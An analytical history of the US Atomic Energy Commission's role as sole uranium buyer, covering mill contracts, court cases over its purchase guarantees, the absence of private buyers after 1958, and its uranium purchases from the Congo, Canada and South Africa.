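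The Commission also used the mill contracts to protect miners. Most contracts required the mill to buy ore from independent miners, up to some share of its needs, and the Circular 5 minimum applied to those purchases. Although the Commission was the only final buyer, it had reason to insist on a minimum price for ore. Hauling ore is expensive, so a miner with one mill nearby faced a local monopsony. The Commission's price for concentrate already allowed for ore at Circular 5 prices, so a mill that paid miners less would have kept the difference, and miners would have had less reason to dig.

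The licence played little visible part in the ore trade. In Circulars 1 and 5, the Commission promised to arrange the licences for ore that miners delivered to it. But sellers to the private Texas-Zinc mill certified on its payment forms that they held a numbered source material licence, so at least some miners had individual licences to sell raw ore.

Being the only customer gave the Commission influence even over sales to which it was not a party. Judge Davis (1967), in *Industrial Uranium Company v. the United States*, describes how a mining company in Arizona tried to keep getting paid for its vanadium after vanadium payments ended. The company proposed a new mill that could recover the vanadium, but the Commission rejected the proposal because the area had enough milling capacity. The company also found another mill willing to pay for the vanadium, but the Commission refused to approve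 the sale. The Commission might have been able to block that sale by withholding a licence, but it hardly needed a legal power to stop the new mill, since nobody would have built one without a contract to sell the concentrate.

From 1962 the Commission also set how much uranium it would accept from each mine. It based a property's market quota, which it called an allocation, on the ore developed there before 24 November 1958 or, in some districts, on past production. Owners applied for quotas for more than 2,500 properties, and the Commission issued 800. Albrethsen and McGinley explain that the Commission enforced the quotas through the mill contracts, which named each mine and how many pounds the Commission would buy from it. If one mine fell short, the mill could not make up the difference with ore from another.

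The quotas limited how much the Commission would buy but did not make further production illegal. From 1963, a mill could produce more than its quota and sell the excess to any licensed buyer. There were no such buyers until 1966, so in practice the purchase quotas worked much like production quotas.

### Does a government that closes a market have to buy?

A miner in the early 1950s could reasonably feel that the government owed him a market, because it had shut out private buyers while urging him to look for uranium. Three cases in the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal government, tested what it owed.

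In *Radium Mines* (1957), Madden treated Circular 1 as an offer by the government, although its wording partly suggested that it only invited offers. It said that a miner with suitable uranium "may offer it for delivery", after which the Commission would send him a contract "ready for his acceptance". Madden also excused the company from sending the ten-pound sample the circular required, because the Commission had made clear that it would not buy the ore. The company still lost because no mill in the area could recover the uranium from its ore, but Madden added that the Commission could not escape its promise by arbitrarily calling ore unrecoverable.

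Madden said that the restrictions on private dealing made a government market indispensable, but he used this point to interpret a promise the Commission had already made. He did not hold that closing the market created a duty to buy. The company also claimed that the government had taken its property without due process of law. Madden thought this claim could succeed only if the uranium monopoly itself was unconstitutional. The company had not argued that, and he believed no such argument could succeed when the whole world was preoccupied with the dangers of nuclear energy.

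Scott and Heppenstall considered two ways a miner could accept a circular if it was an offer. Under a bilateral contract, in which both sides make promises, the miner would accept by promising to sell. Under a unilateral contract, only the Commission would make a promise, and the miner would accept by doing what it had offered to pay for, such as delivering ore. They thought that Madden had gone against the circular's wording but reached a fair result, and that the unilateral reading was more realistic. The Commission did not need a promise to sell from miners who had no other buyer.

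This reading left prospectors at risk, because someone who makes an offer can normally withdraw it until the other side accepts, even after promising to keep it open. If acceptance meant delivering ore, the Commission could withdraw the guarantee after a miner had spent years exploring and digging, even the day before his first truck arrived. His best hope would be promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which courts may enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice.

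The obstacle was *James Baird Co. v. Gimbel Bros.*, a well-known 1933 decision in which Judge Learned Hand refused to apply the doctrine to an ordinary commercial offer that asked for something specific in return. Scott and Heppenstall argued that the uranium guarantees were different because the government had made them to an unlimited number of sellers for a fixed number of years and did not much care which sellers accepted. They also doubted that the Commission could lawfully keep ore that tested below 0.10 percent, because the value of the ore a miner lost had no clear connection with the cost of testing.

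The Court of Claims faced the prospector's problem in *Gay v. United States* (1966). The main company, Northwest Uranium Mines, had started in 1955 with about $100,000. It searched from a small aircraft with a radiation detector and found ore on the Spokane Indian Reservation in Washington State. A Commission engineer estimated the deposit at about 616,000 tons, with an average grade of 0.116 percent. In July 1957 the company proposed a plant to process the ore, and on 9 October it sent a detailed plan. On 28 October the Commission announced that it no longer wanted production to expand, and it never took up the company's plan.

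The plaintiffs claimed $5 million in lost profits. They could not rely on Circular 1, because their ore was far too poor, or directly on Circular 5, because the ore did not come from the Colorado Plateau. They argued instead that the circulars and the Commission's 1956 announcement, speeches, press releases and usual practice together amounted to an offer to buy any uranium ore in the country that a mill could process economically. Their proposals, they said, had accepted that offer.

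The court found no offer that broad. It also refused to apply promissory estoppel, comparing the case to a law school puzzle about when a promise to pay $5 to anyone who crosses the Brooklyn Bridge becomes binding. The court thought that a claimant should at least have reached the bridge, and Northwest had never mined any ore.

The judges reached this conclusion even though they accepted most of the company's account. They agreed that the Commission was the only market for uranium and that no sensible business would have gone further without being sure of a sale. They even thought Northwest had probably been reasonable to rely on the Commission's habit of buying nearly everything. Northwest still had to bear the risk that the policy would change. *Gay* is therefore the clearest evidence that closing a market did not, by itself, oblige the government to buy.

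The *Gay* opinion misdates two of the programme's circulars, though the mistake did not affect the result. The court dates both Circular 1 and Circular 5 to 11 August 1948. Albrethsen and McGinley date Circular 1 to 11 April 1948 and Circular 5 to 1 February 1949. Madden and the findings of fact attached to the opinion also give the April date, and Bryant printed Circular 5's price schedule in a Utah newspaper with its original date of February 1949.

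A miner did win in *Industrial Uranium* (1967), the case of the Arizona company that wanted to be paid for its vanadium. The company had sold ore at Monticello at full Circular 5 prices from 1956 until the Commission told it to sell to Texas-Zinc instead. Texas-Zinc also paid for the vanadium, but stopped in 1958 after the Commission stopped reimbursing it. The Commission refused to resume buying the company's ore at Monticello, where it was still paying other miners for vanadium, so the company had to accept the lower price or stop selling.

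The government argued that Circular 5 covered only deliveries to Monticello. Davis replied that the Commission could not rely on this condition after turning the company away. The government also argued that the guarantee stopped at 1,000 tons per seller per year. Davis read the circular as requiring a written contract for larger amounts while still guaranteeing the price. The government's reading would have limited the guarantee to 3 to 5 percent of the country's ore, which made little sense for a programme meant to encourage large-scale mining.

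The company won only part of its claim. The circular excluded ore with more than 6 percent lime, which the Commission had always bought under special terms, so Davis allowed payment only for the vanadium in ore that met this limit. Judge Nichols dissented because he thought that the company had sold all its ore under separate high-lime contracts, and that courts should not stretch a promise to pay for a metal nobody wanted. The company eventually received $645,000.

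The Commission had used its position as the only customer to cut the price, and the court made it pay because it had promised otherwise. It could avoid this in future by letting its promises expire. After the Circular 5 guarantee ended on 31 March 1962, a mill had to pay independent miners only what its contract called "reasonable" prices.

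## Why there were no private buyers, before and after the ban ended in 1958

Private sales had been legal for almost four years when the ore-price guarantee ended in March 1962, but no mill had made one. Private firms had bought American uranium long before the Commission existed, however, and the government had turned some of them away during the war.

### Private demand before 1947

According to Shumway's *Uranium Mining on the Colorado Plateau*, mines near Central City, Colorado, sold small amounts of pitchblende in Europe from 1871, at first mainly for pigments in dyes, inks, stained glass and ceramics. In the late 1890s a professor in Paris identified the yellow ore of the Colorado Plateau as a new mineral, carnotite, which contains uranium and vanadium.

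Demand for radium, a much rarer element in the same ore, caused the first carnotite boom. Doctors hoped to treat cancer with radium, and by 1913 the Standard Chemical Company held most of the known carnotite and had contracts to sell radium in Europe at $120,000 a gram. Congress seriously considered bills to restrict radium exports and perhaps nationalise the deposits, but Standard Chemical organised enough opposition to defeat them. In 1922 a Belgian firm with far richer ore from the Congo captured the radium market, and for the next decade hardly anyone bought carnotite except the makers of ceramic colours, luminous paint and quack medicines. So by 1946 no radium company had as much to lose from government control as Standard Chemical once had.

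Ceramics were the largest use of uranium itself. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, the industry used about 150 tons of uranium oxide a year before the war, though that figure comes from an account of Belgian exports and may cover several countries. The best-known American product was Fiesta, brightly coloured tableware that the Homer Laughlin China Company introduced in 1936. NIST, the federal standards agency, describes it as an enormous commercial success. Fiesta's red glaze contained up to 14 percent uranium by weight.

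This market was small, but it was larger than American uranium production in 1947, which was 67 tons. If American potters and glassmakers used at least half of the 150 tons before the war, they alone used more than the country produced in 1947. In 1960 the Commission bought 17,637 tons from American mills, and the full 150 tons would have been less than one percent of that.

The government closed this market more than three years before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. The War Production Board's *Priorities* (1943), a list of its orders rationing materials, includes Order M-285 of 26 January 1943. The order prohibited anyone from selling, delivering, buying or receiving uranium for use in glassware, glass decoration, pottery, tile or other ceramics. It was listed with orders on goose feathers, cattle hides and hundreds of other goods, and miners could not have guessed its purpose.

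Shumway describes a broader prohibition on selling uranium, "even in small quantities for ceramic colorants". The order as the Board summarised it covered only glass and ceramics, but this would have made little difference to miners, who had almost no customers outside those industries. The government also confiscated Homer Laughlin's stocks, according to *Fiestaware (ca. 1930s)* by Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU).

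It is unclear when the wartime order lapsed, but after the war the Commission had its own ban on non-nuclear uses of uranium, which kept potters from using it. The Commission apparently lifted the ban in June 1958, and Homer Laughlin brought back Fiesta red the next year. The new glaze used depleted uranium, which is left over after an enrichment plant removes much of the uranium-235 and colours a glaze just as well as natural uranium.

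At least one pre-war customer came back soon after the government allowed it to, but it did not need to buy from a mill because it could use depleted uranium. Only the Commission's enrichment plants produced depleted uranium in the United States, and they produced far more than potters could use. ORAU cites estimates of 4.5 grams of uranium in a plate and two million pieces of uranium-glazed tableware between 1959 and 1969. Even if every piece held as much as a plate, potters would have used only about one ton of uranium a year.

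### Carnotite and the vanadium companies

Private companies also had a reason to buy uranium ore, because carnotite contains vanadium, which steelmakers wanted. Ordinary carnotite contained enough uranium to count as source material, so under the 1946 Act a company that bought it for the vanadium needed the Commission's licence to receive it, even if it planned to throw the uranium away.

The Vanadium Corporation of America and United States Vanadium, a Union Carbide subsidiary, controlled the vanadium trade from the 1930s. In December 1941 the government created the Metals Reserve Company, which set out to stockpile five million pounds of vanadium, according to the Utah Geological Survey. In May 1942 it made United States Vanadium its agent and authorised payments of up to 50 cents a pound. Shumway reports that United States Vanadium told only the Vanadium Corporation about this limit, and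 that the two agreed to pay nearly everyone else 31 cents.

Miners had therefore faced something close to a private monopsony before the Commission arrived. Even 31 cents was well above the 21 cents the two companies had paid, and with government loans and haulage allowances it was enough to raise national vanadium production from 2.5 million pounds in 1941 to almost 10 million in 1943. The government stopped buying in February 1944, when it had enough, and miners across the Plateau stopped work.

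The vanadium companies bought the ore but did not compete with the government for the uranium. A mill that extracted only vanadium left the uranium in its waste, and the army had gotten most of its American uranium from such waste. The more carnotite the steel industry paid for, the more uranium the government could recover. After 1948, commercial demand for vanadium was too low, so the Commission bought the surplus itself.

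A vanadium company could still have wasted the uranium, or kept it in the hope of a better price. The Commission could have used its licensing power to stop this, but paying for the uranium was simpler because it gave mills a reason to recover it. At first it paid very little. In April 1947 it announced that the Vanadium Corporation would buy ore at prices starting at 35 cents per pound of uranium. A ton of ore with four pounds of uranium and 30 pounds of vanadium would have earned $1.40 for the uranium and, at the wartime price, $9.30 for the vanadium. A year later, after miners complained, the Commission offered $1.50 a pound.

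Private firms bought uranium ore throughout the ban, as mills under contract to the Commission, but there was no private buyer for the uranium they extracted.

### The announcement of May 1958

The Commission decided to allow private sales when it had more uranium than it wanted. Time (1958) reported in February that Jesse Johnson, the Commission's head of raw materials, expected to set up a free market soon to help the struggling industry. Buyers would need a licence, to keep American uranium from reaching countries behind the Iron Curtain.

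On 8 May the Commission announced that American producers could sell ore and concentrate to "domestic and foreign buyers for peaceful uses of atomic energy". According to Albrethsen and McGinley, all sales remained subject to licensing, and a mill that had promised its uranium to the Commission needed a release from that commitment. The Commission agreed only to consider such releases, and each one required a change to the mill's contract.

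The revised contracts generally required the Commission's written approval for any outside sale before April 1962. After that, a mill could sell any licensed buyer whatever concentrate the Commission was not bound to take. The stretch-out contracts also barred sales to buyers who planned to resell the concentrate to the Commission. Without that restriction, a trader could have bought a mill's surplus cheaply and sold it to the government at $8 a pound.

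American producers faced strong competition from the start. The Canadian government had announced a similar policy on 7 May, one day earlier. Until then a state company, Eldorado, had been the sole buyer and seller of Canadian uranium. Canada had nineteen mills by the end of June 1958, and their output was approaching 15,000 tons a year.

No American mill sold concentrate privately until 1966, according to Albrethsen and McGinley. By 1962 the Commission could see that private demand would still be too small to support the industry when the Commission's purchases were due to end in 1966, which was partly why it offered the stretch-out.

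Some of the earliest private contracts were with foreign buyers. Utah Construction & Mining, which ran a mill in Wyoming, agreed to three private sales totalling about 3.2 million pounds for delivery between 1967 and 1970. A Swiss utility took at least 740,000 pounds for the first fuelling of a 350-megawatt power station at Beznau, and a company owned by eight Swedish utilities took at least 765,000 pounds.

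### Eight years without a sale

The years from 1958 to 1966 are the usual evidence that the ban on private sales had made no difference. The argument runs as follows:

1. From 8 May 1958 a mill could lawfully sell concentrate to a private firm.
2. If the ban had been keeping buyers away, some of them would have bought soon after it ended.
3. No mill made a private sale until 1966.
4. Therefore something other than the ban was keeping buyers away.

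From May 1958 mills could sell to private buyers, but until April 1962 they needed the Commission's approval, and they had already promised the Commission their output at a good price. A private buyer would have had to persuade the Commission to release the uranium and then offer the mill at least as much as the government was paying.

This probably stopped few sales. The Commission was trying to reduce its purchases, so it had little reason to refuse a release, and there is no sign that it turned down a serious buyer. The contracts also cannot explain the absence of private buyers after April 1962, when mills could sell their surplus without approval. There were willing sellers by then, too. The Commission would not buy concentrate from ore that companies had developed after November 1958, so the owners of that ore should have been glad to sell to anyone else for less than $8 a pound.

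The ban on selling concentrate was probably one of the least important considerations for a utility deciding whether to build a reactor, because the government supplied the fuel. If the ban had discouraged utilities from building reactors in the early 1950s, there could still have been fewer buyers in the 1960s, after it ended. A reactor takes years to plan and build before it needs fuel.

A glut of uranium gave buyers another reason to wait. Time reported in November 1957 that the country would be able to produce 15,000 tons of concentrate a year by 1959, easily enough for its military and power needs. The president of Anaconda, which owned the country's richest mine, said that if his company found good deposits it would "sit on them until the demand picks up". With so much ore still in the ground, a utility that expected to need uranium in 1966 had no reason to buy it in 1959, and a speculator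 had little reason to buy it either.

No private buyers bought concentrate from the mills, but some refined uranium did reach private users in other ways. Homer Laughlin obtained depleted uranium for its glazes. In September 1958 the Commission listed natural uranium metal and compounds among the goods it would no longer supply, because commercial firms could provide them. Those firms may have been using uranium that originally came from the Commission.

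The conclusion is therefore fairly safe for the years after 1958, as long as it covers only the ban on selling concentrate. The ban may have mattered more in 1947, when the country produced hardly any uranium and potters who had used it a few years earlier were still in business.

### Fuel that only the government could own

The opposing argument is that buyers were missing because Congress had left them nothing to do with uranium. This is the claim that downstream closure had removed private demand:

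1. Apart from minor uses such as ceramics, the only reason to buy concentrate was to make reactor fuel.
2. Until 1954 private firms could not own power reactors, and until 1964 they could not own enriched uranium or plutonium.
3. A firm that cannot own the fuel has no reason to buy the raw material for it.
4. Therefore the law had removed private demand, and ending the ban on sales could not bring it back.

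The restrictions ended in stages. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel. In August 1964 the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act let companies own the fuel too. It also authorised the Commission, from 1969, to enrich customers' own uranium for a fee, a service called toll enrichment. A utility could then buy concentrate from a mill, have it converted and enriched, and own the result.

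| Period | Private sale of concentrate | Private power reactor | Private ownership of enriched fuel | Private sales by mills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 to August 1954 | Banned | Not allowed | Not allowed | None |
| August 1954 to May 1958 | Banned | Allowed under licence | Not allowed | None |
| May 1958 to March 1962 | Allowed with a licence and the Commission's approval | Allowed under licence | Not allowed | None |
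| April 1962 to August 1964 | Allowed with a licence | Allowed under licence | Not allowed | None |
| From August 1964 | Allowed with a licence | Allowed under licence | Allowed under licence | First sales in 1966 |

The timing fits the argument well. Private sales began about two years after the 1964 law, but had not followed either of the earlier changes. The foreword to an Atomic Energy Commission annual report from the mid-1960s shows how far official thinking had moved. It states that government control remained essential for security and public safety, but that nuclear energy was now an ordinary part of American industry and no longer "a Government preserve".

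But utilities also began ordering large reactors in the mid-1960s, so the timing would look much the same even if the 1964 law had made no difference. To separate the two explanations, we need to know whether private firms would have wanted many reactors earlier if they could have owned the fuel.

Most of the evidence suggests that companies would not have bought uranium even if the law had allowed it. They could build reactors from 1954, but soon found that the plants cost far more than expected. Time reported in November 1957 that the estimate for a plant Consolidated Edison was building north of New York had risen from $55 million to $90 million. At Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the country's first major nuclear power plant, Westinghouse had spent 80 cents on research and development for every dollar it spent building the reactor. Between 50 and 60 firms planned to make reactor equipment,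 and the Commission expected only a few to survive. Owning the fuel would not have solved any of these problems and might have made them worse, since a utility would have had to pay for the fuel years before it sold any electricity from it.

The first fuelling at Beznau, the plant in the Swiss sale, required about 370 tons of concentrate. Private buyers would have had to fuel about 48 such plants for the first time in 1960 to match the Commission's purchases from American mills that year.

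Still, the government did supply fuel that private owners might otherwise have bought. In February 1956 the President approved the release of 40,000 kilograms of special nuclear material for power and research reactors at home and abroad, according to the Atomic Energy Commission. If all of it was uranium-235, it was equivalent to at least 8,000 tons of concentrate, at 11 pounds of uranium-235 to the ton. That is less than half of what the Commission bought in 1960, and reactors would have used it over many years. Even so, if reactor owners had needed to find their own uranium, some American mill would probably have sold to a private buyer before 1966.

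Private ownership of enriched fuel also mattered less for some reactors than the argument assumes, because a reactor can run on natural uranium if its designers choose suitable materials. British power stations of the 1950s did. An American company could have bought concentrate for such a reactor after 1958, although the government would have owned the plutonium it produced. But American utilities mostly preferred designs that needed enriched uranium.

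Foreign buyers provide the best test of whether American law explains the lack of private buyers, because Congress could not stop a foreign utility from owning a reactor. Britain needed natural uranium, and from July 1958 it took 1,500 tons of oxide a year, all from Canadian production that the Commission had contracted to buy. American law on private reactors cannot explain why Britain did not also buy from American mills. Britain had a convenient supply in Canada, at a time when the Commission was glad to give up some of its uranium.

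By contrast, a foreign utility that needed enriched uranium before 1964, such as the owner of the Beznau plant, would normally have obtained it from the American government's stock without buying any concentrate. The 1964 law may therefore have mattered as much to the Swiss and Swedish buyers as to Americans. But neither foreign buyer would have needed much uranium sooner, because their power stations were not ready for it.

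A private purchase of concentrate for an ordinary American reactor required permission to sell, the right to own the fuel and a reactor worth building. Until 1958 all three were missing, and the lack of any one of them could have kept buyers away. Lifting the ban on sales had no visible effect because the other two were still missing. This does not show that the ban would have been harmless if the country had had many profitable reactors. The shortage of profitable reactors was probably the main obstacle until the early 1960s. The lack of a right to own fuel mattered too, but mostly because it sent a fairly small demand through the Commission instead of directly to the mills.

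### Three different versions of 1950

In 1950 American miners produced ore containing about 320 tons of uranium oxide, according to Shumway. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb the year before, and the Commission wanted much more uranium than it could get. We can better judge what each part of the Commission's position did by imagining a change to one part at a time.

Suppose first that Congress had never required a licence to transfer source material, but had kept the rest of the law and the Commission's purchases. The supply of uranium would have been much the same, because the Commission would still have provided its prices, roads and buying stations. Potters might have returned to the market, but they had managed without uranium for seven years and could hardly have outbid a government paying between $7 and $12 a pound for concentrate. They might have pushed the price up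 slightly if the Commission had insisted on getting every ton.

Without legal exclusivity, the Commission would have had more trouble keeping uranium from foreign governments. American firms were barred from the later stages of the industry, but that would not have stopped a foreign government's agent from buying ore or concentrate and shipping it out of the country. The Commission's contracts entitled it to the output of the mills that had signed them, but a miner could have sold raw ore to anyone who paid more. To keep uranium from the Soviet Union, the Commission would have had to buy everything itself or rely on general export controls, which someone could have evaded by falsely describing the cargo. It is fairly certain that supply and price would have changed little. Nobody knows how many foreign buyers would have tried, so we can only guess how much uranium they would have obtained.

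If Congress had kept the licence but let private firms own reactors, enriched uranium and plutonium, almost nothing would have changed in 1950. No power reactor existed, the technology was secret, and an enrichment plant cost far more than a company could afford without government contracts. The supply and price of concentrate would have stayed the same, and the Commission could still have refused to let a private firm receive any. But denial would have become harder at the later, more dangerous stages of production, because private firms could have owned enriched uranium and plutonium, which are much closer to a bomb than concentrate is.

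This second version is less certain for later years. If utilities had been free to own their fuel in 1954, they might have bought some concentrate by the end of the decade, provided the Commission also licensed the sales. Purchases of a few hundred tons a year would have helped miners who had lost their market in the freeze of October 1957, but would barely have affected the price, which the government had set at $8. The effect could have been much larger only if private ownership had also made reactors cheaper or better, and there is little reason to think it would have.

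Finally, suppose the law had been the same but the Commission had not bought uranium from American mines and mills. Production would have collapsed. This is the most certain of the three results because something close to it happened several times. Prospectors in San Juan County, Utah, staked 151 claims in 1942 but only four in 1944, the year the wartime vanadium programme ended. They staked 292 in the first nine months of 1948, when the Commission raised its prices and began to buy ore directly. Many then stopped work in late 1948 and 1949 because prices were still too low and the new plant at Monticello kept breaking down.

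The freeze of 1957 had a similar effect, even though the Commission still honoured its existing contracts. Western miners told Congress that they could not sell enough of their ore and that prospecting had virtually stopped, according to Time. Neither they nor Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico expected private customers to rescue the industry. The miners asked the government to stockpile uranium, and Anderson drafted a bill for the Commission to buy 7,250 tons.

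Without the Commission's purchases, miners would still have dug up some uranium along with vanadium, and it would have ended up in mill waste. The amount would have been small, since commercial demand for vanadium in 1946 kept one mill running at half capacity. If the Commission had also refused to license potters, uranium would have had no market price, and carnotite miners would have been paid only for their vanadium. The Commission could have kept nearly all uranium in the United States out of private hands at almost no cost, but it would have had to find virtually all the uranium for its weapons abroad.

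## Uranium bought abroad, where American law did not apply

The Commission got most of its uranium from abroad until well into the 1950s. In 1953 American production made up 32 percent of what it received, according to its *Summary of Semiannual Status Report to the President*. That year the Belgian Congo sent 1,600 tons, South Africa 500 and Portugal 100, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*. Canada was the other main foreign supplier. All sources together provided less than half of the 9,150 tons a year that the planned programme would need. American mining then boomed, but foreign deliveries grew too. For fiscal 1956 the Commission expected at least 11,350 tons from abroad and about 4,500 from home, a foreign share of roughly 72 percent.

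Congress had no power over foreign sellers, so American law did not stop a mine owner in the Congo from selling to France or the Soviet Union. The Commission had to rely on money and whatever help the sellers' governments would give. Its foreign purchases therefore come closest to testing purchasing power without legal exclusivity. The test is imperfect because the United States could also offer its allies military protection and a share in atomic technology.

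### The Combined Development Trust

The United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust in June 1944 to buy uranium and thorium, another metal that can be turned into fissionable material. They later renamed it the Combined Development Agency. General Leslie Groves, who ran the army's atomic bomb project, chaired the trust, which reported to a committee of American, British and Canadian officials. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves had already gathered information on ore in more than fifty countries. The army moved tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account to hide the purchases from Congress.

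The Trust wanted ore for weapons and to keep it away from the Soviet Union and other countries. Buying a good partly so that nobody else can have it is called pre-emptive buying. A pre-emptive buyer has to take whatever is on offer, even after he has enough for his own use. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, from December 1945, record that the Trust's policy was to try to secure "exclusive control of all deposits and supplies", wherever they were. The committee reaffirmed the policy at that meeting.

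The policy also called for fast mining. Groves told the committee that he hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. Once the ore had left the country, a later government could not sell it to somebody else.

By buying together, the two governments also avoided bidding against each other. During the war they agreed that the United States would use the Trust's ore for weapons. According to State Department files, this left Britain with no reserve of its own. *Uranium politics of gatekeeping* (Asuelime, 2013) describes the bargaining that followed. In 1946 British negotiators threatened to leave the joint arrangements unless they received a substantial quantity, and obtained a large share of that year's Congo ore. Early in 1948 Britain gave up the Congo's whole output and its own unallocated stocks. In return it got limited technical information, and the United States accepted that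 Britain would make its own fissionable material. The Congo's mine owner could not profit from this rivalry because the two governments settled it between themselves.

### The Congo: one mine and one government

The Shinkolobwe mine belonged to a Belgian company, Union Minière du Haut Katanga. According to POWER, its director, Edgar Sengier, accepted a French offer for his stockpile before the war that included half the royalties on any patents, but the German invasion of Belgium ended the deal. He shipped about 1,250 tons to New York and offered it to the American government in early 1942, without success. That September an army officer agreed to buy it, along with some 3,000 tons still in Africa, for $1.04 a pound, a purchase that required only money and a willing seller.

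To secure future ore, the Trust also wanted a commitment from the Belgian government. It made a commercial contract with African Metals, which sold Union Minière's ore, for about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, or 1,720 tons. The government's side of the bargain is in a secret memorandum that the Belgian foreign minister sent to London, Spaak (1944), *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador*. Its main terms were:

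- Belgium would control all uranium and thorium ore in its territories, and would make sure that the company delivered what it had sold.
- The United States and Britain would have first refusal of all such ore from the Congo until the contract was complete and for ten years afterwards. Belgium had to offer them the ore before offering it to anyone else.
- Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and industry, but could use the ore for energy only with the agreement of the other two governments.
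- The United States and Britain would help the company get materials to reopen the mine. If they ever used the ore for commercial energy, they would let Belgium take part on fair terms.

Belgium's promise to control the ore was stronger than the Trust's right of first refusal because it applied whether or not the Trust bought anything. Under first refusal alone, Belgium could have offered other countries any shipment that the Trust turned down. Keeping Congolese ore from other countries therefore depended on Belgian officials using Belgian law.

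The company still bargained hard over later contracts. In 1945 African Metals insisted on a gold clause, which protects the seller against devaluation by tying the price to the value of gold. Britain accepted the clause for its share of the cost. American law did not allow one, so the United States paid a 15 percent premium on its own share instead.

The agreement also depended on continued support from Belgian politicians, most of whom had never seen it. In 1947 the American ambassador, Kirk, was puzzled that there had not been more pressure against it. He wrote in *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Under Secretary of State (Acheson)* that if he were the Russians, he would try to get the terms published and turn Belgian opinion against them. According to another State Department document from that year, many people knew roughly where the ore was going, and only the Communists objected.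 In August 1949, answering a Communist senator, the Belgian prime minister denied that any secret treaty forced Belgium to reserve Congo uranium for a foreign power, according to Papers Past's *Disposal Of Congo Uranium Ore*. His denial is hard to reconcile with the 1944 memorandum, unless he thought that giving first refusal on the ore was different from reserving it.

### The quarrel over the Congo price

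Belgium had expected atomic technology as well as money. In 1949 one of its representatives suggested to the State Department that Belgium might, for example, have a research reactor, perhaps in the Congo if Belgium was not safe enough. Otherwise, the United States might admit Belgian scientists to part of its own reactor programme. The Americans and British replied that they could not share commercial atomic energy because it did not yet exist, but they offered technical help.

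By 1951 the main dispute was over money. The price had risen from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40, including an export tax of $0.90, and was due to reach $3.90 that summer. The buyers were also putting $13 million into the mine and its surroundings. They argued in the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom* that uranium had no world market, so the only fair starting point for the price was the cost of production.

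In the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, the Belgians replied that pricing by cost makes sense for goods that are plentiful or easily replaced. But the Congo's deposits, they said, were small and might run out by the end of the contracts. They also cited Union Minière's calculation that the buyers were paying $2.00 to $2.50 a pound more for ore from Colorado.

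Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly. The seller will not accept less than his costs, and the buyer will not pay more than his alternative would cost. Costs alone do not determine where the price falls between those limits. By the buyers' account, the $2.50 left after the export tax was more than the cost of production. If Union Minière was right about Colorado, the buyers' alternative cost at least $5.40. The price of $3.40 was therefore probably in the lower half of the range.

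The Belgians wanted a much higher tax and mentioned an extra 200 francs a kilogram, about $1.80 a pound. That would have raised the price to $5.20, just below the cost of Colorado ore. The buyers offered $8 million over four years, or 40 cents a pound on the 10,000 tons they expected.

The two sides were bargaining over a sum that was small by the standards of the weapons programme, and the Commission does not seem to have been determined to keep the price down. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951), the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, said at a meeting in June that he could get the money from Congress more easily if Belgium simply imposed the tax, because he could then tell Congress that the United States had no choice but to pay.

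### Canada: a state company with one customer

In January 1944 the Canadian government took all the shares of Eldorado, the country's main uranium seller, at $1.35 each, according to *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry* (1962). Eldorado had been a private company, and had opened a mine at Port Radium in 1932 to produce radium and silver, with little success. Prospectors could look for uranium without special permission, but needed a permit to drill, remove samples or sell ore. Private mines could sell only to Eldorado until 1958, so the Commission could get the whole country's output by dealing with one company.

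The two governments earmarked for the United States all the uranium that Eldorado produced or had contracted to buy, with deliveries to end by 1962. Eldorado resold the private mines' output to the Commission at no profit. The private mines received an average of $10.30 a pound, partly because they wanted to recover their whole investment within five years instead of the ten that South African producers accepted.

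The Commission also held options to buy more Canadian uranium, but had no duty to use them. The Canadians understood from a gentleman's agreement that it would use at least some. By 1959 the Commission had plenty of American uranium, and in November it announced that it would not take up the options, although Canada had offered lower prices and slower deliveries. *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry* accuses the United States of exporting its glut to protect its own miners. Employment in Canadian uranium mining fell from 13,626 in August 1959 to about 6,000 at the end of 1960. Over roughly the same period, the population of Elliot Lake, a mining town in Ontario, fell from 25,000 to 15,000.

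Canada nevertheless kept control over where its uranium went. When it allowed private sales in 1958, it limited each sale for research and testing to 250 pounds, and the total for any one country to 2,500 pounds, unless that country had an atomic cooperation agreement with Canada. Canadian permits restricted exports to any buyer, so even uranium that the Commission did not want could not be exported freely.

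### South Africa: uranium from gold-mine waste

South Africa's gold ore also contained uranium, but only a few ounces to the ton. The uranium was worth extracting only from waste that the gold mills had already crushed, and mining companies had no reason to build the necessary plants without a customer. The army had been able to buy a stockpile in New York, but South Africa had none for the Trust to buy.

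The British expected their ally Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, to let them buy all the uranium his country could spare. When they asked him for an option in December 1945, he refused to commit his government to an obligation "the implications of which none can foresee". Asuelime thinks Smuts saw uranium as a second great industry beside gold and wanted the dollars that direct sales to the United States could bring. Smuts had also brought uranium under state control. According to Time's *South Africa Yellow Mud*, anyone who discussed the project faced up to 20 years in prison under his Atomic Energy Act.

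Officials worked out an outline contract in Washington in June 1948. *Memorandum by Mr. R. Gordon Arneson to the Secretary of State* describes a purchase of 10,000 tons at the cost of production plus a profit and a royalty, paid half in dollars and half in sterling. The sellers could deliver up to 1,500 tons at no more than $25 a pound and the rest at no more than $9. At those maximum prices the uranium would have cost $228 million, or an average of $11.40 a pound, more than three times what the Trust was paying for Congo ore in early 1951.

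The sellers still took more than two years to agree. Smuts had lost the election of May 1948, and the new government was in no hurry. It asked for American support in other matters, apparently at the United Nations, and for the same kind of access Belgium had to secret information. When Britain devalued the pound in 1949, the sterling price of gold rose by 40 percent, which gave the mines more reason to concentrate on gold.

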